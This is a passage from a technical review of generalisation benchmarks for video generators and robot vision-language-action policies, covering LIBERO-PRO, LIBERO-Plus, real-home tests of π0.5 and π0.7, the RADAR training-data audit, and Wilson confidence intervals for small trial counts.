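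They also judged each video by itself. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check for 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. Both videos in a pair have to be right, but that alone would lower the pass rate only to about 41%. Cai and colleagues stress that an evaluator who sees one video at a time can miss such failures, but judging by their results, most are probably caught. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, the outcome was wrong in only 8.3%.

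A single score for each pair can hide two opposite faults. A model may produce the same video twice despite the change, or a completely different scene. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, measure these faults separately. In simulated chains of collisions, they delete, move or resize one object, or change its mass, and run the simulation again. Their *Effect* score measures whether movement appears or disappears where it should, and their *Preserve* score measures whether the unaffected movement stays the same. All nine models they tested had low Effect scores, and the best Preserve scores were about 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1. As with Stability, the models' general weakness partly explains these scores. Even with no change to the scene, the areas of movement in the generated and simulated videos overlapped by 0.194 on average.

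*CRONOS* (2026) varies the camera angle, the background, and the type and appearance of the object in simulated falls, collisions and occlusions. It found large inconsistencies in openly available models, which often failed to generate even the simple events correctly.

### Tools that cannot do the job

In AxE Bench, a variant need not be any stranger than its original. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, instead made their scenes increasingly unusual. Their benchmark, also known as Tailor-Bench, has 80 everyday tasks, each with five tools:

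- one *regular* tool, such as a screwdriver for a screw;
- two *unconventional* tools that would still work, such as a coin;
- two *impossible* tools that would not, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot.

The *predictive* prompt asks what will happen when someone uses the tool, while the *descriptive* prompt also states the result. Human judges and a vision-language model answered a checklist for each video, with questions such as whether the object ended up in the right state and whether the force was applied in a sensible place. The table shows the resulting *interaction accuracy* for predictive prompts, with the vision-language model's score before the human one.

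| Video model | Regular | Unconventional | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 63% / 72% | 40% / 49% | 36% / 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 61% / 80% | 48% / 47% | 34% / 42% |
| Wan 2.2 | 49% / 51% | 25% / 28% | 17% / 30% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 45% / 47% | 23% / 34% | 22% / 20% |

All four models did much worse with unusual tools, but the size of the drop depended on who or what judged the videos. Veo 3.1 scored 33 points lower with unconventional tools than with regular ones when people judged the videos, and 13 points lower with the automatic judge. The researchers collected 1,080 images and videos from eight models, which is only about 22 for each combination of model, tool type and prompt version if evenly spread. Most of the differences between unconventional and impossible tools are therefore too small to interpret.

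Li, Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to models memorising common pairings of tool and task, similar to the case-based behaviour that Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls. They did not check how often any pairing occurs in the training data, and could not have done so for Sora 2 or Veo 3.1. Instead, a language model and human reviewers decided which pairings were unusual. An unconventional tool can also be harder to depict for other reasons. For example, turning a screw with a coin takes a more awkward grip than using a screwdriver.

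Tailor-Bench is a fairer test than the word "impossible" suggests, because the correct video shows an event that ordinary physics allows. When a sponge is used to cut a carrot, the correct video shows the sponge bending against the carrot and leaving it whole. Requiring the sponge to slice through would make a poor test, because a good model of the real world should not predict that. A robot's planner needs to predict when an action will fail so that it can reject that action.

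The predictive prompts are still somewhat ambiguous for a video generator. Its developers trained it to produce what users ask for, and someone who asks for a video of a sponge being used to cut a carrot may want to see the carrot cut. A model could therefore show the sponge succeeding even if it could predict the failure. The descriptive prompts remove this ambiguity by stating that the attempt fails, but they hardly helped. Sora 2's human score with impossible tools was 45% without the description and 47% with it. Sora 2 also did no better with unconventional tools when the prompt described their success. Misunderstood requests therefore probably explain little of the failure, at least for Sora 2.

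## Simulated robots when the table is rearranged: LIBERO and its successors

Unlike a video generator, a robot policy has to move an arm, and in a simulator a program can check whether it completed the task. The most widely used test of this kind for vision-language-action models (VLAs) is LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Many policies now succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but some of these failed almost every time when researchers moved the objects or asked for a different object.

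### Why LIBERO is an in-distribution test

Most researchers use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. According to *PAIR* (2026), the suites vary the spatial relations between objects (Spatial), the objects themselves (Object), the goal (Goal) and the length of the task (Long). A typical instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The policy is trained on demonstrations of the tasks and then attempts each one 50 times.

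LIBERO's tasks differ from one another, but the policy trains on all of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test keeps each task's instruction, visual background, objects and success condition the same as in training. Only the objects' starting arrangement changes, and by so little that a person can hardly see the difference. *APT* (2026), which introduces a policy that scores 96.1% on LIBERO, likewise treats the benchmark as a measure of in-distribution performance.

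### Moving the objects and changing the task

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing LIBERO's tasks in five ways:

- *object*: the colour, texture or size of the objects;
- *position*: where the objects stand;
- *instruction*: the wording, but not the meaning;
- *task*: the target object or the action, using elements that occur in training;
- *environment*: the background and lighting.

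The policies tested were OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, and two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. Each had 50 attempts per task.

Zhou and colleagues report that the policies' success rates were above 90% on the original tasks but fell to nearly zero when positions or tasks changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite when the positions changed, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Changes to the objects' appearance, the wording or the background lowered success rates less, though the effect varied between policies and suites.

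The researchers also moved an object step by step away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than about 0.2 units away, and π0.5 at about 0.4. A test at a single large distance would not have shown this difference, because all three models would have failed.

Some of the failures were on new combinations of familiar tasks. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

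### Do the policies replay memorised movements?

Zhou and colleagues made three further changes to the salad-dressing task. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm picked up the dressing as before. They conclude that the policies rely on memorised movements instead of understanding the task.

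If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can identify the task from the image alone, without learning what the words mean. Similarly, if a world model learns from an expert that always acts the same way in a given situation, it can predict what happens next without using the action.

The gibberish test is the weakest of the three because it has no correct response, so a robot that carries out the only task it has practised in a scene is not obviously wrong. A better test is a valid instruction with a different target. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the target in training had always been the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the attempts they examined, the arm went for the soup.

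Fei and colleagues also found that the policies rely on camera images rather than replaying movements blindly. Success fell to nearly zero when all the cameras were blacked out, but three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with only the camera on the robot's wrist working. The policies seem to use the images largely to select a practised movement, with limited ability to adapt it to a new position.

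The words of an instruction can disrupt a policy's behaviour even when the policy makes little use of their meaning. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that generates actions differently, did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found that adding distracting text to the instruction cut its success rate to 0.4% of the normal level.

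### LIBERO-Plus: 10,030 variants

LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. The changes can be large. The camera may move to twice its normal distance, and the noise includes dense fog. To change the layout, Fei and colleagues either added unfamiliar objects or moved the target.

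They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved, and kept 10,030. They then graded the variants by how many of four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved them. Level 1 contains the variants that all four solved, and Level 5 contains those that none solved, so all four score zero at Level 5 by definition. The levels measure how difficult the variants were for these four policies in 2025, not how far each variant lies from the training data.

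The table compares success rates on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, with separate results for four of the seven factors. The first three rows come from Fei and colleagues. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested ABot-M0, a VLA that they combined with the language model Qwen3.5-4B. The π0.5 figures come from Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-WAM*.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera | Arm's start | Layout | Lighting |
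|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 8.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 68.9% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.03% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.5% | 69.4% | 75.3% | 86.2% | 96.7% |

None of these policies trained on the LIBERO-Plus variants. OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0 perform almost equally well on LIBERO, but ABot-M0 loses about 17 points on LIBERO-Plus and OpenVLA-OFT about 27. The camera and the arm's starting pose are still the hardest of the seven factors for the newer policies.

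### A collapse or a moderate drop?

π0 scores almost zero in parts of LIBERO-PRO but 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Much of the difference comes from what the evaluators changed. In 6,955 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, or 69%, they altered only the camera, lighting, background, image noise or wording. The objects and the arm start where they did in training, so a practised movement still works if the policy recognises the scene. Another 15% change the arm's starting pose, and the remaining 15% change the layout, in some cases only by adding objects.

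When LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' positions or the task, the movement a policy learned in training is usually wrong. If another object now stands where the salad dressing used to be, a policy that reaches for the old position will pick up the wrong thing. Some later papers call this position test a "swap". LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, preserves the relations that identify the target, so a bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it.

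Averages hide the rest of the difference. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) gives π0 an average of 36.0% over the five LIBERO-PRO changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.3% for π0 on the position and task changes. If both figures applied to the same version of π0, its average on the other three changes would be about 60%. π0's average of 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus also includes a success rate of only 6% when the arm started in a different pose.

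The strength of each change also matters. Chen and colleagues tested seven policies with 22 kinds of change at three strengths, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's position. Average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur but 2.2% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths.

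### Newer policies on LIBERO-PRO

The gap on LIBERO-PRO has narrowed but is still large. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) introduces a policy trained on the original LIBERO tasks but not on the LIBERO-PRO changes. It succeeded in 93.0% of attempts with changed wording and 71.9% with changed objects, but only 18.1% with changed positions and 21.5% with changed tasks. Its average of 51.1% was slightly below the 53.4% listed for π0.5.

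Guo and colleagues report a bigger improvement on the position and task changes, where their policy, VPP2, scored 45.0%, compared with 11.0% for π0.5 and 3.8% for X-VLA, another VLA. VPP2 is a world-action model built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts the next eight seconds of video in one step, and a smaller network uses this prediction to produce two seconds of movement.

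VPP2 differs from the other policies in more than video prediction, so its score does not show that video prediction caused the improvement. Guo and colleagues trained the video generator on a large collection of robot and human videos with detailed captions. They also used a separate vision-language model to split instructions into steps, which could help when the task changes. The 45.0% score also came after post-training specific to the benchmark. If that training included rearranged scenes, the score would not be a purely out-of-distribution result.

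### Training on the changes used in the test

The same problem affects LIBERO-Plus, which has its own training set. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded movements in altered scenes and kept more than 20,000 successful attempts. Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. ABot-M0 scored almost the same, 80.03%, without being trained on altered scenes.

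The test scenes differed from the training scenes in details such as camera angle, which was five degrees different. But the policy had now practised with many camera angles, so a new one fell within the range it had seen. Its score on changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

The training set contained no altered starting poses of the arm. Training on other kinds of change still helped a little with them, raising success from 21.7% to 30.3%, but this remained far below the success rate for every other factor.

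Later papers do not all use the same training data. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports results with and without the LIBERO-Plus training set, and its 82.3% comes from the version trained on that set. *FAVR* (2026) adapts a policy with 14,347 demonstrations in altered scenes before testing it on the same seven factors. Comparing either result with ABot-M0's or π0.5's would mix in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

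### Colosseum V2 and a check against real hardware

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simulator and new tasks, including 12 for a pair of arms. The benchmark has 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts for each combination. The paper compares π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without large-scale pretraining. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes.

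ACT did better in familiar conditions, with average success rates of 29.2% on one-arm tasks and 44.5% on two-arm tasks, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Changes in appearance lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10. These averages exclude tasks with a base success rate below 10%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its pretraining on images and text from the web. Some of the difference may reflect π0.5's lower starting success rate, which left less room for a drop.

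A small drop in their language tests can be misleading. ACT's success rate hardly changed when they replaced the instruction with random words, probably because ACT doesn't use instructions. On the two-arm tasks, π0.5 lost 63.6% of its success rate when they rephrased the instruction and 87.8% when they used one from another task. The drop from rephrasing shows a real weakness, but the drop from using another task's instruction is harder to interpret, because a policy that follows that instruction will fail at the original task.

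A change can also make a task easier. Enlarging the handled object often left the success rate unchanged or raised it, since a bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. Randomising the objects' starting poses did much more harm, especially with two arms, where π0.5's success rate fell by 51.4%.

To find out whether the simulator predicts real results, Morgan and colleagues trained a new ACT policy on physical versions of five tasks. They tested it under seven conditions, including one with no change, with 20 attempts for each combination. Across the 35 combinations, the success rates in simulation and reality had an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the best-fitting line was

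$$s_{\text{sim}} = 0.86\,s_{\text{real}} + 15.1.$$

A real success rate of 50% corresponds to about 58% in simulation. With each result expressed as a share of the success rate with no change, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average.

This is good enough to identify a change that halves a policy's success rate, but not to rank changes whose effects differ by a few points. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since each combination was attempted only 20 times. The check also left out VLAs and the randomised poses that caused so much trouble in simulation.

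### Several changes at once

A robot in a different kitchen may face new lighting, a new camera angle and a new layout together. Fei and colleagues tested whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful attempts, which simplifies to

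$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is zero if each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of normal attempts, 60% with a new camera angle and 45% with image noise. The new angle leaves two thirds of the successes and the noise leaves half, so we would expect a success rate of $0.9\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=30\%$ with both. If the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts with both, $\Delta$ is about −0.02.

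Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes drawn from six kinds, with 2,000 trials per condition. The model consistently did worse under paired changes than separate tests of each change would have predicted.

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested twelve VLAs on larger combinations of disturbances. They first ran the policies without these disturbances on 270 scenarios. Some scenarios were new instances of tasks within LIBERO's range of objects, layouts and instructions, while others went beyond that range. The average success rate was 32.9% within the range and 7.2% outside it. π0.5 did best, with 64.1% and 45.5%. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0% overall, compared with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO.

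The time limit may explain part of these low scores. Xiao and colleagues allowed only 10% more steps than people needed on average, so a slow but otherwise successful attempt would count as a failure.

They then added disturbances and measured the share of its undisturbed performance that each policy kept, with 100 meaning no loss.

| Changes applied together | Average of 12 policies | π0.5 | X-VLA |
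|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting pose and errors in its movements | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Object size, movement errors, image shift and camera position | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Eight changes, including background, lighting, object size and movement errors | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

X-VLA did best with the first combination and almost completely failed with the third, so a policy's result on one combination does not show how it will do on another. Xiao and colleagues chose combinations that sharply lowered the scores of two reference policies without reducing both to zero, so the results reflect difficult cases rather than typical ones. The decline also does not show that mixing categories of change is especially harmful, because the number of individual changes rises from two to four to eight.

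They also trained π0.5 on demonstrations of difficult scenarios and tested it on others. With the second combination of changes, its score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after training on LIBERO-Plus data, where each scene had only one change. The test scenarios were new, but the training had included the same combination of changes. The gain therefore shows that targeted training works, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle combinations absent from its training.

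### Does learning to predict the future help?

A policy can learn to copy movements without representing their effects. Lin and colleagues tested whether adding a prediction task makes a policy less dependent on familiar conditions. Their world-action model, JEPA-WAM, uses a fixed image encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2. The encoder converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers.

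During training, this encoder processes the current image together with one from 31 steps later. The policy sees only the current image and has to predict the combined description. Its prediction error is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\cos(\hat y_n,y_n)\right),$$

where $y_n$ is the true description of patch $n$, $\hat y_n$ is the predicted one and $N$ is the number of patches. Half of this error is added to the error in the movements, so training reduces both. Lin and colleagues remove the prediction component before the robot starts work. The robot never compares possible futures as a planner would, and any benefit comes from what the shared network learned.

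JEPA-WAM scored 96.7% on LIBERO and 79.2% on LIBERO-Plus, without large-scale pretraining on robot data. The researchers also trained versions without prediction, to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the prediction task. The table shows these versions' success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| Version | Camera | Arm's start | Background | Noise | Layout | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
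| DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders, no prediction | 60.0% | 61.9% | 88.0% | 64.2% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| V-JEPA encoder, no prediction | 78.7% | 40.9% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| V-JEPA encoder with prediction | 79.2% | 59.2% | 94.6% | 83.6% | 76.1% | 79.2% |

Changing the encoder added 3.8 points, and the prediction task added 2.2. Prediction helped most when the arm started in a different pose, but it recovered most, not all, of what the policy had lost there with the new encoder. With rearranged objects, success fell by about three points.

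Adding the same prediction task to π0.5 raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 84.5% to 86.3% and its LIBERO score from 96.9% to 97.8%, so the gap between the two shrank by only about one point. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, success rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in familiar scenes but only from 37.2% to 37.5% in randomised scenes, so the gap grew from 38 to 47 points.

Predicting images does not guarantee robustness either. WorldVLA, which learns to generate the next camera image as well as the next movements, scored 79.1% on LIBERO in Fei and colleagues' tests and 25.0% on LIBERO-Plus. With a changed camera viewpoint, it succeeded in 0.1% of attempts. It had no wrist camera to rely on instead, so this result does not isolate the effect of prediction, but learning to predict images from one viewpoint did not teach it to cope with others.

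## Real robots in new rooms with new objects

In a simulator, researchers can change only the camera position, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen faces a new layout, dishes, lighting and drawer handles all at once. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a robot under these conditions in three real homes that were not in its training data.

The policy was π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that also did comparatively well in the LIBERO tests. Here it controlled wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. It had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and labelled images from the web. Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first outputs the next step, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements to carry it out.

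The researchers awarded points for parts of each task:

| Task | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | For each of four dishes, one for lifting it and one for placing it in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | One each for lifting the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | One each for picking up the garment, getting it into or onto the basket, and getting it fully inside | 3 |
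| Make the bed | One each for covering the sheets, placing each of two pillows, a very neat blanket and very neat pillows | 5 |

The robot attempted each of the first three tasks ten times in each real home. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently in all three homes, and that its scores there were similar to those in the mock kitchens and bedrooms they used for most comparisons. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. All four tasks occur in the training data, so the study tested familiar tasks in new places.

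### More homes in training

To test how much the variety of homes matters, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so versions with more locations had less data from each. Average scores in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. Even the three-location version's training data included other homes, because all versions were first trained on recordings from other robots, including arms fixed in place in a variety of homes.

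The researchers also trained a model on recordings from the test rooms. It scored about the same as the 104-location model, which had no training data from those rooms, so the measured generalisation gap was close to zero. But with about 40 trials per model, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of several points.

Two more models learned only from mobile-robot recordings, one from those made in the test rooms and the other from those made in the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse, so recordings from the test rooms were less useful than the broad mixture of other data.

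A separate test used new objects. The robot faced five objects and had to move the one named in the instruction. That object was always farther away than the others. A policy that ignored the instruction would pick the right object at most about 20% of the time. Some objects, such as tongs and scissors, were new examples of kinds in the training set. Others, such as a funnel and safety goggles, belonged to kinds missing from it. Success rose with the number of locations for both groups, but faster for the kinds in the training set.

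Leaving out the web data made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about the unfamiliar kinds of object. This suggests that the model had learned something about them from pictures and text, so an object the robot has never handled, such as a funnel, may still have appeared in the model's training data.

### Unfamiliar tasks for a 2026 model

Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a successor to π0.5, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them much more reliably than π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6.

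The researchers acknowledge that the training data are so broad that they cannot easily quantify how new the test instructions were, so they wrote deliberately unusual ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". π0.7 again did better than its predecessors, and better still with help from a world model. The world model uses the current camera images and the next step to generate images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and the policy moves towards that result. It is based on an image generator trained on web data, which may help it interpret unusual descriptions.

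Other tests required the robot to go against its training. In the training recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and moved food from the fridge to the microwave. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, much as Fei and colleagues had asked for the tomato sauce where the target had always been the soup. π0.7 improved significantly on the earlier models in these tests too.

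The most unfamiliar tasks included loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which a person coached the robot step by step. Success with coaching shows that the robot can carry out each step with a new appliance, but not that it can work out the steps itself. The researchers can then use the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps. They also had π0.7 fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavier, longer arms for which it had no laundry recordings. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with those arms.

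π0.7 learns partly from recordings of earlier models' test runs, which could have let test conditions leak into training. To prevent this, Ai and colleagues excluded all recordings from tests of generalisation.

### What the robot sees, what it is told and how it must move

A score from a new home does not show which of the many differences caused a failure. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing at a time. They classify each change by its effect on the policy's inputs and on the movement it should produce:

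- a change is *visual* if the initial camera images differ;
- it is *semantic* if the instruction differs;
- it is *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently.

A change can have more than one of these effects, which gives seven possible categories. An orange plate is only a visual change. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural, because the arm has to reach somewhere else. A heavier carrot that looks the same is purely behavioural, as is oil on the table that does not show on camera.

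This classification does not measure how far a test is from the training data. Moving a carrot by two centimetres and moving it by forty fall into the same category, though the training data may include only one of those positions.

Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy to real robots in BridgeV2-★. This benchmark is based on Bridge V2, a public collection of robot recordings, and has four base tasks at a sink and 55 changed versions of them. Three VLAs were trained on Bridge V2 and on 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task. Each model had five trials per condition, for a total of $(4+55)\times5\times3=885$ trials. The table gives success rates calculated from the published counts.

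| What changed | Example | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Put carrot on plate" | 70% | 95% | 90% | 51/60 (85%) |
| View | Orange plate | 36% | 51% | 57% | 108/225 (48%) |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" | 25% | 20% | 33% | 62/240 (26%) |
| View and movement | Carrot farther away | 45% | 40% | 58% | 114/240 (48%) |
| Instruction and movement | "Put carrot in sink" | 30% | 35% | 15% | 16/60 (27%) |
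| All three | A ball replaces the carrot | 20% | 15% | 20% | 11/60 (18%) |

The π0 model here is a reimplementation by other researchers, and MiniVLA is a smaller model related to OpenVLA. The benchmark did not include purely behavioural changes.

The average for visual changes combines very different results. The policies succeeded in 8 of 60 trials (13%) with the camera moved, and in 100 of 165 (61%) with distracting objects or new colours. Results with the moved camera also varied by object, as π0 failed all five trials with the carrot but succeeded in all five with the knife.

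New instructions were harder for the policies than new views, although all three policies contain a pretrained language model. None succeeded when the instruction referred to the carrot as the object on the counter, or to the pot as something for boiling water. Two tasks always shared the same starting scene, so the policies could not identify the task from the picture alone. All 15 trials of a spelling test also failed, possibly because of a mistake by the evaluators. The base task was to put the plate in the sink, but the listed instruction is "put plait on plate", which would explain the failures if the robots actually received it.

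In the category where both the instruction and the movement changed, 13 of the 16 successes came from "put carrot in sink". The other three instructions, including one to rotate the knife, had 3 successes in 45 trials.

Training OpenVLA on a larger collection of robot data instead of Bridge V2 barely improved its handling of changes in view and movement, where successes rose from 17 to 19 of 40 trials. Gao and colleagues conclude that the larger collection improved this significantly, from 22% to 48%, but the 22% is for a version trained on the larger collection without the new demonstrations of the base tasks. Those demonstrations therefore explain the improvement. The larger collection looks more useful for changes in view alone, where successes rose from 12 to 21 of 40, and in instruction alone, where they rose from 15 to 22.

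### Driving instead of grasping

New instructions were also harder than new views in a study of wheeled robots without arms. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) trained five policies on simulated driving tasks and then tested them under changed conditions. GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, did best in familiar conditions, followed by π0.5. SmolVLA completed only some of the tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and ACT did badly even in familiar conditions, so their results under changed conditions are weak evidence about generalisation.

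The effects differed by type of shift:

- *Visual:* GR00T stayed above roughly 70% with new scenes, camera views, starting positions and target positions.
- *Semantic:* All five policies had difficulty with target objects missing from training, and none could find the Finnish flag. GR00T and π0.5 coped with "human" in place of "person", but only GR00T understood a chair as "the object to sit on".
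- *Spatial:* No policy coped well with unfamiliar distances or angles in commands such as "Move 2.5 meters forward". On lines longer than those in training, GR00T's error rose substantially, while π0.5 often continued successfully.
- *Procedural:* When the robot had to visit familiar objects in a new order, only π0.5 showed some success, and it did not always complete the sequence.

A new camera view hurt performance far less here than at the sink in BridgeV2-★. The robot had both an onboard and an external camera, and GR00T kept working as long as the target was visible to at least one of them. In BridgeV2-★, moving the camera probably changed the apparent position of everything the arm had to reach.

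Salimpour and Hazara also varied the sensors used for avoiding obstacles. In familiar conditions, GR00T's success rate rose from 8% with a colour camera to 30% with a depth camera added, and to 58% with a laser scanner as well. When the researchers masked the scanner's readings, GR00T often crashed or stopped early. π0.5 rose from 15% to 30% with the depth camera but fell to 8% with the scanner. Extra sensors can therefore improve performance in familiar conditions but also introduce a new way to fail. These results come from a simulator, and the only tests on a physical robot were three illustrated runs with GR00T.

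### How new is a new kitchen?

Physical Intelligence can exclude every recording from a particular kitchen, but another kitchen in the data may look almost the same. The numerical checks in AnyGoal would not rule this out, because nobody has the positions and angles of every object in a million robot recordings.

Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, developed an automatic audit called RADAR for this purpose. It works as follows:

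1. A VLA processes the first image and the instruction of the test and of every training demonstration. For each, a program records part of the VLA's internal activity as a list of numbers.
2. The program selects the training demonstrations whose lists are most similar to the test's, usually 20 of them.
3. A vision-language model compares the test with each selected demonstration. It describes differences in features such as lighting, object position and shape, and judges whether the same movement would work.
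4. If a demonstration matches in both appearance and movement, the test is in-distribution. If the best match is in movement only, the test requires visual generalisation. If no movement matches, it requires behavioural generalisation.

Using a vision-language-action model (VLA) for the search matters because two kitchens can look different but require the same movement. The VLA's internal activity shifted more when the required movement changed than when the appearance changed. In controlled tests, over 96% of the selected sets contained a demonstration needed for the right verdict.

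The comparison was less reliable. The table shows how often RADAR gave the right verdict with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the vision-language model. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Task | Familiar | New view | New movement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Unzipping a lunch bag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
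| Folding a dress | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.2% |

With the dress, RADAR recognised familiar tests almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. The new tests often differed only subtly from the familiar ones, for example by using a slightly different dress size.

Gao, Sadigh and colleagues then applied RADAR to 35 BridgeV2-★ tests, and it matched the original human labels in 77.1% of them. The search through all of Bridge V2 found similar scenes and objects but no demonstration with exactly the right movement, so the labels depended on the demonstrations of the base tasks. In a collection of more than a million demonstrations for another robot, RADAR also found tests that people had labelled in-distribution even though a person was standing in the background.

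RADAR examines only the first image and the instruction, so it cannot detect a heavier object or a tighter fit that shows up during the movement. It also does not estimate how large a change is. An outside evaluator would need access to the training recordings, and the audit does not cover the web images from which a VLA learned to interpret pictures.

### Four out of five and forty out of fifty

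Real trials are slow, so evaluators often run only five per condition. Four successes in five trials and 40 in 50 both give a success rate of 80%, but they are very different as evidence. A *95% confidence interval* shows how different. If evaluators repeated an experiment many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, a common formula, the Wilson interval, is

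$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 4 successes in 5 trials, this gives $0.67\pm0.29$, or 38% to 96%. For 40 in 50, it gives $0.78\pm0.11$, or 67% to 89%. The five-trial result could come from a robot that usually fails or from one that almost never fails. Even 5 successes in 5 trials give an interval from 57% to 100%.

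*ThinkWorld* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLA of the same name on a real two-armed robot, with five trials per setting. Like JEPA-WAM, the model learns to predict future images in compressed form, but it makes these predictions only during training. The tasks were matching colours, hanging cups and sorting objects. The unfamiliar settings had new colours, objects or surroundings, or required a new path. The table combines the results from the three tasks and adds a Wilson interval for the unfamiliar settings.

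| Policy | Familiar | Unfamiliar | 95% interval, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkWorld | 60/60 | 52/60 | 76–93% |
| MolmoAct2 | 47/60 | 25/60 | 30–54% |
| LaWAM | 29/60 | 24/60 | 29–53% |
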